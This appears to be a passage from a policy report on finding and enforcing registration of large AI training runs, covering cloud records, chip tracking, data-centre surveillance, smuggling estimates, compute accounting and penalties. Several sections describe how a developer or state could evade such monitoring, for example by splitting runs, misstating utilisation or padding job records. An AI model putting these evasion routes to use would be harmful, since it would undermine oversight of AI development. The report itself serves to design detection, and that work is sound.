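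A developer that rents chips in Europe could lose access to them, but it may have nothing to declare, because the EU's duty depends on placing a model on the market. New York's RAISE Act also covers models developed in the state, so it could cover a foreign developer that trains a model there but has no customers in New York. That developer would have to register only if it also passed the revenue test.

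For the last developer, A is zero, so P is zero whatever the fine. The EU could easily rewrite its law to cover this developer, but the developer would neither gain from registering nor lose from failing to register. It might still register to please a future customer or because its own government told it to.

Regulators could also put pressure on someone the developer depends on. The United States got foreign banks to report American customers by threatening the banks' American income, which worked even on banks with no branch in the country. A developer with no ties to Europe may still rent computing from a company that has European customers, and that company would have European business to lose if it refused to report large jobs. This pressure would be much harder to apply if the developer owned its chips and ran them in its own building.

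The remaining option would be to work through the developer's own government. Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, each member state is responsible for what happens on its territory, so inspectors don't need leverage over every company. A similar agreement on AI could reach a developer with no foreign business, provided its government had joined and wanted the training run declared. If the government was paying for the run and wanted it kept secret, the registration duty would fail, as North Korea's promise to declare its plutonium did.

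## Whether undeclared training runs can be found

A government can pressure a developer's suppliers, or another government, only if it has some reason to suspect a training run exists. A large run can't be completely hidden, because it occupies thousands of chips for months, and those chips need a building and a power supply.

The size of that footprint depends on the threshold. Take chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second that run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip does

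10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.5×10^21 FLOP.

Dividing each threshold by that figure gives the number of chips. A chip of this kind draws roughly 1.4 kW, counting its share of the servers and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and the rest of the building add another 20–50%.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power for the computing equipment | Power for the whole building |
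|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 2,900 | About 4 MW | 5–6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 29,000 | About 40 MW | 49–61 MW |

A 4 MW training run wouldn't stand out, because ordinary data centres are often larger than that. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), an article for the research firm BloombergNEF, reports work at 831 data centre sites and more than 23 gigawatts under construction at the end of September 2025. If both figures cover the same sites, the average is about 28 MW. A 40 MW run would need a site larger than that average, and probably well above the typical site, since a few giant projects pull the average up. It would still look small among AI data centres, because the 99 on Epoch AI's list average about 160 MW.

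More efficient hardware and lower-precision numbers would shrink the footprint further. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis uses about 0.85 kW for the computing power of one H100. At that efficiency, the 40 MW would fall to about 24 MW. Epoch AI also believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as the example assumes. At the same utilisation, that would roughly halve the number of chips needed.

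A developer with a big data centre could do an undeclared training run there, without a separate building. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 2% of it for 100 days. Anyone looking for undeclared runs therefore needs evidence about what happens inside large known sites as well as evidence of unlisted sites.

### What cloud companies know

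Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which keep records of their customers' use for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could use the records to work out what type of job a customer ran and how much computation it took.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer reserved, for how long, and how fast the connections between them were. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, would treat a customer's use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long period as evidence of a large training run. The company can then estimate the total computation from the number of chips, their speed and the time.

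This gives only an upper limit on the size of the run. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 of the chips in the example for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could do just over 10^26 FLOP. If the customer used a third of them to answer its own users' questions, the training would come to about 7×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American thresholds but far above the European one. Billing records would give an official good grounds to ask about the job, but not to impose a fine.

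Cloud companies normally can't see what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a safety test, because that would require access to the customer's code and data. They do know who is paying, or at least which company's name is on the account, and that name may be the most useful information they have about a hidden actor.

The evidence is much weaker when the developer owns the cloud. Some of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity also train large models, and their reports on their own usage are another form of self-declaration. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so a company couldn't escape them by not counting itself as a customer. This would close the legal gap, but the regulator would still depend on the company's honesty.

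### American rules on cloud customers

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers. But the measures that have advanced since President Trump revoked the order are export controls aimed mainly at China, and they don't generally require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a large cluster.

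For years the Commerce Department did not regard renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). It had not passed the Senate by mid-November, when the department issued its own interim rule tightening controls on remote access through data centres in other countries, as Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports.

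NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan analysis that enforcing the bill might mean making Asian cloud companies verify their customers and obtain licences. But a check for Chinese customers wouldn't require a cloud company to report a large training run by an American or European customer.

Nvidia has also told buyers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could stay within that limit and still rent 50,000 to a single Chinese developer, well over the 29,000 in the example. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some form of customer identification, the American government can't know how China uses rented computing power.

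### Following the chips

Chip sales could reveal developers that own their chips. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large transactions, which regulators could use to map who owns big clusters. An order for 29,000 advanced chips would be hard to overlook in such a report, but one for 2,900 might look like any other business purchase.

Public sales totals are far too rough for a residual based on them to reveal an individual run. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch AI compiled its sales database from financial reports and analysts' estimates. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the researchers found an error in their ownership figures that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.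 A million H100s could carry out more than 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

Sales records also go out of date when a buyer resells the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced AI chips are and to tell the government if they suspect that any have reached a prohibited user. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

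Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the measure in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

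One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this would work. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds for the round trip puts the chip within

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × t / 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in any large Chinese city. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart think current chips need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

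A location check on this scale would help against smuggling but would do much less to find undeclared runs, because a chip can be in the right country, with its lawful owner, and still be used to train an undeclared model.

### Satellites, permits and power

Epoch AI's researchers have shown that outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre from public sources, though most of the researchers' searches begin with a tip. In one case, they read that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. The buildings they found matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

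Once they have found a site, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside:

power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. That estimate was unusually accurate. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site estimated at 40 MW could therefore easily be anywhere from 29 to 56 MW, enough for 20,000 to 40,000 of the chips in the example. The estimate wouldn't be enough to determine whether the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

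In the United States, permits fill some of the gaps. Data centres usually have diesel backup generators, which need an air quality permit, and the application often names the owner and describes the planned buildings. Other countries may publish much less. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then listed were Chinese and attributes this to a lack of open sources.

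Individual Chinese sites can still be studied. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a November 2026 analysis that estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or three times what the example run needs.

None of this evidence shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI (2026) points out that a data centre can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users, and the contracts identifying them are often secret. Electricity records could show that a site was busy for months, but the site could have been answering millions of users' questions rather than training a model.

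### Working backwards from a model

If a developer releases a model without reporting how it was trained, officials can test the model and try to infer the computation behind it. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its errors on text it has not seen, falls smoothly as training compute rises. In a simple version of this relationship, with loss L, compute C, and constants a and b,

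L = a × C^(−b), so C = (a / L)^(1/b).

The inferred compute is very sensitive to the loss. For example, if b is 0.05, a 1% error in the loss changes the estimate of C by about 22%, and a 5% error changes it by a factor of about 2.7. An official who starts from scores on standard tests must first convert them into a loss, which adds more error.

Erben and colleagues think regulators could use the method for spot checks on models supposedly well below the threshold. If a developer declared 10^24 FLOP and the model performed like one trained with 5×10^25, the regulator would have a reason to ask for records. The developer might answer truthfully that it had found a more efficient way to train. The method therefore works best for choosing whom to question, and it can't help with models that developers keep private.

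### How much computing power is on public lists

Public lists of AI hardware have improved quickly. The table compares Pilz and colleagues' list of clusters with successive versions of Epoch AI's list of data centres, starting with the one described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

| List | Date | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, 501 leading systems from 2019 to 2025 | Early 2025 | About 10% of all AI chips produced, by performance |
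| Epoch AI, 13 American sites | November 2025 | About 15% |
| Epoch AI, 86 sites | September 2026 | 44% |
| Epoch AI, latest | 3 December 2026 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

Epoch AI's coverage tripled in about a year, while the total stock of AI computing power was growing fast. It estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a list that added no sites for nine months would lose about half its coverage.

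If the central estimate is right, 54% of the world's capacity is at sites that aren't on the list. The correction of April 2026 implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time, so the unlisted sites would hold nearly 11 million, enough for more than 370 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Most of the unlisted capacity is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that the researchers haven't catalogued yet. A government with access to permits, sales records and grid connections could presumably cover much more.

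Even a complete list of sites could omit training runs, so the 46% is best read as the share of capacity for which an outsider would know where to start asking about them.

### How many chips have been smuggled

Smuggled chips are the part of the total most likely to be missing from a government's own records. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

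Epoch AI first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say are missing or diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 haven't necessarily gone to China, and most of the allegations have yet to be proved in court.

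The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling had come to light, which is the most important number in the calculation. They took 25% as their central value, partly because of detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would mean a total of about 375,000, and a rate of 10% would mean 3 million. Epoch AI's interval is lower because it discounts the allegations.

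As a check, they estimated the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the known cases. Their combined estimate is also fairly close to the 452,000 estimated by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, summarises an earlier study, which estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone.

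Two of the three estimates rely on the third, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used numbers from the same study to model the black market. If the think tank misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Trade statistics are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods. The research group C4ADS (2026) has used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace restricted chips to likely users, including universities.

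Together, 660,000 H100-equivalents could carry out about 23 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and the low estimate of 290,000 could carry out ten. But smuggled chips have many owners. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The estimate shows that a large amount of computing power is outside official records, but not that anyone has assembled it into a hidden cluster.

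### Why sceptics doubt that thresholds can work

A European regulator can compel very little of this evidence on its own. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign cloud companies to accept European law or foreign governments to help. Most chip sellers are also based outside Europe. When a developer owns its data centre, as several of the largest do, there may be no third party to ask.

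Efficiency is a deeper problem, because it affects the threshold itself. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A developer could then match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with less and less:

| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Chips for 100 days | Power for the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
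| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 FLOP | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

The run would fall below the American thresholds after one year and below the European one after three. The physical evidence would shrink at the same rate. A regulator that lowered the threshold to keep up would have to look for smaller clusters among a much larger number of lawful ones.

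Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of initial training could miss the source of new abilities. When he wrote, companies were getting large improvements from models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. As a result, many more companies might produce advanced models, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few.

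New York and the EU currently count reinforcement learning and other later training towards a model's training compute total, but not the computation the model uses each time it answers a question. A model below the threshold could therefore perform much better than its training compute suggests if its owner gave it enough time to reason.

Dividing training across several sites or providers also weakens any threshold that applies to a single cluster.

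### Countermeasures

To detect divided training, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which could then add up each customer's use. The reports could replace each customer's name with a code so that rival cloud companies wouldn't learn who was training what.

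Seferis and Fist conclude that this would probably work if fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs, and if those companies keep suitable records, know their customers and share the results. The companies already collect much of the technical data for billing and maintenance. Sharing the results would be the hardest condition to meet, because companies in the United States, Europe and China would answer to different governments. The scheme would also do little to find runs by a developer that owns its chips and reports to nobody.

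Seferis and Fist don't claim that detection would be perfect. They would count it as a success if evading detection stretched a training run to three years or more, because developers usually want a new model within about 18 months and other models would have overtaken the late one. That standard is reasonable for a commercial race, but it is less reassuring if the concern is a fixed level of danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, which a late model could still reach.

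Scher and Thiergart propose measures against more determined evasion. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. If governments feared that a training run might be split across sites, they might have to monitor quite small sites as well. Engineers could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips, so that each group could still run models that answer users' questions but the groups couldn't train a model together efficiently. This would need physical access to the data centre but no access to the owner's code.

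To handle efficiency gains, Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, instead of tracking a fixed level of ability as it takes less computation to reach. They would review the threshold regularly. The footprint would stay large, because the most advanced models normally use a lot of computation. The regulator would give up on listing every model as capable as last year's best, which is acceptable for a register meant to identify the leading developers but not for one meant to find every dangerous model.

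Jurisdiction is less of an obstacle for the United States than for Europe, because the United States has more large AI data centres than any other country and its companies own most of the computing power. The EU could make some progress without new legal powers by encouraging developers to ask their cloud companies for usage records and attach them to their notifications, as Erben and colleagues suggest, but a developer with an undeclared run would be unlikely to volunteer such records.

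### A known laboratory, an unknown company and a secretive state

Officials already know whom to ask about a well-known laboratory, and public sources may show where its largest clusters are. But they can't see from outside one extra run among many lawful jobs. Epoch AI notes that data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average. At a site with 1,000 MW of capacity, that range spans 200 MW, five times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Satellite and power data are therefore very unlikely to reveal the run. If the laboratory rents its chips, the cloud company's records could reveal it. If the laboratory owns them, officials would need its internal records.

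An unknown company would be easier to find at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25, as long as somebody had to report it. To get the 29,000 chips for the larger run, it would have to become a very large customer of a cloud company or a chip seller, and either could report it. If both had to, a regulator would probably find most such companies. Under current rules, the regulator would have to rely on a tip, a news story or the release of the model. A company that needed only 2,900 chips for the smaller run would be one of many customers of that size, and the regulator might not identify it even with mandatory reports, unless they covered much smaller orders.

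A state that wants to hide a run can order its cloud companies to keep quiet, keep building permits secret and falsify its trade figures. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch, and the chips are better evidence of AI work than buildings are. Tracking chips would be most effective against a state that has to import them, and much harder with one that makes its own, unless that state let inspectors into its factories.

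Tracking would also start too late to cover the chips already smuggled into China, and even the low estimate of their number is ten times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Those chips will become a smaller share of the world's total as newer ones come into use, but the number needed to cross a fixed threshold won't rise. Until they wear out or someone accounts for them, a lack of evidence would not be enough to show that a state holding them had no undeclared run.

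## How a training-run register could be enforced

Unlike a foreign observer, a national regulator can order developers on its territory to report each training run, keep records and let someone check them. New York's register doesn't list training runs, and the EU's notices cover only models meant for the EU market, so some of the steps below would need new laws.

### When to report a run

A developer learns only gradually how much computation a model will take. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a law could require the developer to notify the authorities.

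| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of requiring notice then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough size of the model and the most computation it could use | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The design and the approximate amount of data | Estimates still rough |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results from smaller trial runs | The plan may still change |
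| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final set-up and the chips set aside for it | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | How the chips are actually performing | Late for prevention |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final total | Too late for prevention |

One proposal is to require notice when the developer commits its resources to a training run. By then it has finished its trial runs and can estimate the total computation with high confidence, but it hasn't yet used most of it. A regulator that asked for notice at the planning stage would probably hear about many runs that later shrank or never happened.

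The dates are approximate, because developers publish little about how they plan. Elsewhere in the same study, Erben and colleagues put the final decision on computing three to four weeks before training. The difference matters under the EU's two-week rule. Suppose a developer commits its chips on 1 March and starts training on 8 March. If the two weeks run from the commitment, the notice is due on 15 March, a week into the run. A regulator that wanted notice before training starts would need a rule requiring it.

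The notice should let an official reproduce the developer's estimate. Erben and colleagues propose that it state the number and type of chips for each phase of training, their expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The developer would send more detail when training ended and again when the model was final. A register meant to expose undeclared runs should also record which cluster the developer uses, so that officials can match the notice to the cluster owner's records.

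Continuous training has no obvious moment of commitment. A developer might update one model every week, using 4×10^23 FLOP each time. No single update comes near the European threshold, but the total reaches 10^25 after 25 weeks. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should begin when a developer commits to a programme of training that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. With a six-month period, this developer would have to give notice at the start.

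A developer could avoid such a rule by keeping its plans vague. A second trigger based on computation already used would make this harder. If developers also had to report when they reached half the threshold, this developer would have to report in week 13, whatever it said about its plans.

### Checking the declared amount

Erben and colleagues would require developers to estimate their training compute twice, once from the chips and hours used and once from the model's parameters and training data. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

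That leaves a wide range in between. The model in the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, needed 3.6×10^25 FLOP. If its developer claimed to have used only 4 trillion tokens, the model formula would give 9.6×10^24, just under the European threshold, but the chips and hours would still give 3.6×10^25. That nearly fourfold gap is too large for two honest estimates but well short of tenfold. A regulator would do better to ask for records whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and to presume a breach only above a factor of ten.

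A more careful developer would falsify both estimates. Utilisation is the easiest part of the hardware estimate to misstate, because language models typically train at 20% to 60% of peak speed. Claiming 20% instead of the true 40% would halve the declared total to 1.8×10^25, still above the threshold. To get below it, the developer would also have to claim that its 16,000 chips had trained for at most 36 days instead of 65.

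Cloud companies and electricity suppliers also have records of those days, because they bill for the computing and meter the power. At 1.4 kW per chip, the computing equipment would use about 19 gigawatt-hours in 36 days and about 35 in 65 days. Erben and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison, since the EU's rules already require developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use. They accept that comparing a developer's own figures with one another can't expose false figures that are consistent. To detect those, the regulator needs access to the hardware or figures from someone else.

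The average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time would be enough for most checks on a registered training run. With 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and logs from every chip would be unmanageable.

Erben and colleagues would leave abandoned experiments out of a model's computation total because they don't contribute directly to the finished model. But those experiments can use a lot of computation, and if the register omits them, an inspector can't tell their chip time from that of an undeclared run.

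### Accounting for a site's computing

Compute accounting deals with this by covering everything a known site does. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a record of what its chips have done, inspectors check the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The amount left is

unexplained computation = capacity × (1 − share explained).

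Suppose a site could do 5×10^26 FLOP in a year, about what 40,000 of the chips in the example could do at 40% utilisation. If inspectors can explain 97% of that, 1.5×10^25 FLOP is unexplained, which is enough to hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26.

The same percentage means much less at a larger site.

| Site | Yearly capacity at 40% utilisation | Share to explain to rule out 10^26 FLOP | Share to explain to rule out 10^25 FLOP |
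|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips | 5×10^26 FLOP | More than 80% | More than 98% |
| Colossus 2, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.9×10^28 FLOP | More than 99.5% | More than 99.95% |

Data centres are so complicated that inspectors are unlikely to account for 99.95% of the computing done in one. If the threshold stays fixed, the standard also gets stricter as sites grow, because the share of computing a site can leave unexplained halves each time its capacity doubles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade.

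Small amounts of unexplained compute can also add up across sites. Ten sites with 1.5×10^25 FLOP unexplained at each would total 1.5×10^26, enough for a run above the American threshold if the developer could divide the work efficiently. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained compute at every site that one developer can use.

An operator could also exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. If the jobs at the 40,000-chip site needed 10% fewer chip-hours than the operator recorded, another 4.9×10^25 FLOP would be available for a hidden run. That would bring the total to about 6.4×10^25 FLOP, more than four times what the records show. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how fast the declared jobs could have run. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems.

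Operators would also need to account for idle time. A chip waiting for work uses less power than a busy one, so power meters could support an operator's claim that part of the site stood idle. Without meters, it would be hard to tell an honest operator with spare capacity from one hiding a training run.

### What chips and network equipment could record

Inspectors would have less to reconstruct if the equipment kept records that the operator couldn't alter. In 2023 Shavit proposed that AI chips log their own activity, that regulators inspect the logs and that governments monitor the chip supply chain. Inspectors would also need a directory of who owns the chips to be confident that a developer had reported all its training. *OHGOOD* proposes an international non-profit body to keep one. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective but say the technology isn't available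 yet.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The second processors could combine their records and certify that training a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that no model trained on a given set of chips had exceeded that number, which is close to what a regulator looking for undeclared runs wants to know. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign these statements.

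Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Until most large clusters have such devices, a developer could use older chips that lack them for a run it wanted to hide.

A more recent design records the traffic at the edge of the data centre without modifying the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every connection to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later pick some of them and require the operator to supply the original data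 to a secure facility. A computer there checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared jobs would have produced that data.

The inspector wouldn't have to check everything. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector tests k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to calculate that 3,200 tests would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand. A run of 10^25 FLOP at the 40,000-chip site would take up 2% of the year's computation. If the operator falsified the same share of its records, about 150 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This assumes that a test always detects a false record.

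The device is meant to make it very hard to get the results of training out of the building unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model inside. It works only if guards or other security measures block every other way of sending the results out. Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built or tested it, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. For now, a regulator would have to rely mainly on site visits, bills and people.

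### When a fine is large enough

A developer that weighs only costs will register if the cost of registering, R, is less than pP, where p is the chance that the authority finds it and P is the resulting loss. For most developers, R is little more than the cost of some paperwork. But if a developer has a product that would earn $10 million a month and expects the regulator's questions to delay the product by two months, its R is about $20 million.

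The table shows how high p must be for registration to be worthwhile, if the maximum fine is the only loss from not registering. It assumes that New York would apply its larger fines to a failure to register, which isn't certain, and that one dollar equals one euro.

| Cost of registering | New York, first violation ($1 million) | New York, later violation ($3 million) | EU, turnover up to €500 million (€15 million) | EU, turnover of €20 billion (€600 million) |
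|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 7% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| $2 million | Never worthwhile | 67% | 13% | 0.3% |
| $20 million | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 3.3% |

New York's fines are large enough to make a careless company file its forms, but they won't persuade a developer to register if it expects to lose $20 million by doing so, even if it is certain to get caught. The computing alone for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million at the earlier assumed price, so the fine for a first violation is less than 1% of that cost. The state could increase the total by treating each undeclared run as a separate violation, if the courts agreed, but it would take eight violations to bring the fines to $22 million.

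The EU's fine based on a percentage of turnover works much better against large companies. A start-up with little turnover but billions from investors would face a fine of at most €15 million, although it might gain as much from hiding a training run as a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

A $15 million fine alone would not make registering pay for the developer of the delayed product, whatever the value of p. If the developer also lost a year's access to the market when the authority found it, it would lose another $120 million. P would then be $135 million, and registering would pay if p were above 15%.

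A law could forbid cloud companies and chip sellers from serving unregistered developers. This would affect even developers that use their models only internally, since they have no customers to lose but still need chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a technical equivalent, in which chips cannot run computations above a set size without a current licence. Neither measure would do much about a developer that already owned enough ordinary chips.

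A regulator can also lower R, the cost of registration. When p, the chance of detection, is 5%, cutting that cost by $1 million affects a developer's decision as much as raising the fine by $20 million. Keeping the filing confidential and answering questions quickly may therefore bring in more developers than a large increase in penalties, at least while p is low.

### Staff who report a hidden run

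People who work on a run can raise p without any new technology. If each of n people who know about it has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, the chance is 18% if 20 people know and 87% if 200 do. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a developer would choose people it trusted and might give them shares in the company.

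Protecting whistleblowers should raise q. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports, with confidentiality and protection from retaliation for those who give their names. They would extend these arrangements to staff at cloud companies, who may notice a large job and have no loyalty to the customer. The EU's whistleblower law already covers breaches of the AI Act, though Erben and colleagues leave open whether it is strong enough for this purpose.

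A reward could compensate an informant for losing their career. If it were 10% of the fine, the informant would get at most $100,000 for a first violation in New York, and €60 million if a company with a turnover of €20 billion received the maximum fine. The New York reward might not cover a year's pay for a senior AI engineer, so the state would have to raise its fines or fund rewards from another source. German tax disclosures surged after North Rhine-Westphalia bought Swiss account data, which suggests that paying for information can be worthwhile.

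### Designing the opening window

When a register first opens, some developers will already have carried out training runs that they never declared. A window for late declarations can bring these runs onto the register, but evidence from offshore accounts suggests that the threat of detection matters more than the chance to declare late. The window should therefore close just as the regulator begins to receive new information that could expose undeclared runs.

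Suppose a law opens a register on 1 April and gives developers until 30 June to declare every run above the threshold in the past year, including runs they abandoned or kept private. Developers know from the start that on 1 July cloud companies must report every customer that used enough chips for such a run, and chip sellers must report every large order. These reports also cover the past year, so a developer can't escape them by ending its run or moving it elsewhere after the register opens.

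The end date has to be firm, unlike those of the American offshore programmes. A developer that misses 30 June should still be able to register, but with a penalty that rises over time. It should lose that option once the regulator has identified it, just as Americans already under investigation were shut out of the offshore programmes. Otherwise a developer's best plan would be to wait until the regulator contacted it.

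Relief should cover only the fine for registering late. A developer that came forward would still be liable for an accident it had concealed or a false statement in its filing. One that has concealed an accident therefore still has a high R and may not come forward. Broader relief would bring in more of these developers, but others would learn that they could conceal an accident now and settle later. The narrower relief seems better for a register meant to prevent serious harm.

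The regulator could also use the July reports to measure how complete the register is. If the reports listed 30 developers with declarable runs, and 24 of those had registered by the deadline, the register would be about 80% complete among developers that rent their chips. The regulator could then write to the other six. It would need to check developers that own their chips separately, using chip sellers' reports and inspections of the developers' sites.

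New York's current window has a firm end date but no equivalent of the July reports, so a developer unknown to the state will be no easier to find on 2 January than in December.

### An international census of chip clusters

A national register can't cover training runs abroad. The most ambitious proposal for dealing with that is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. The proposal begins with a count of chips. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitored those above 10^22. The ban would prohibit many models that are lawful today, but countries could adopt the chip count without it.

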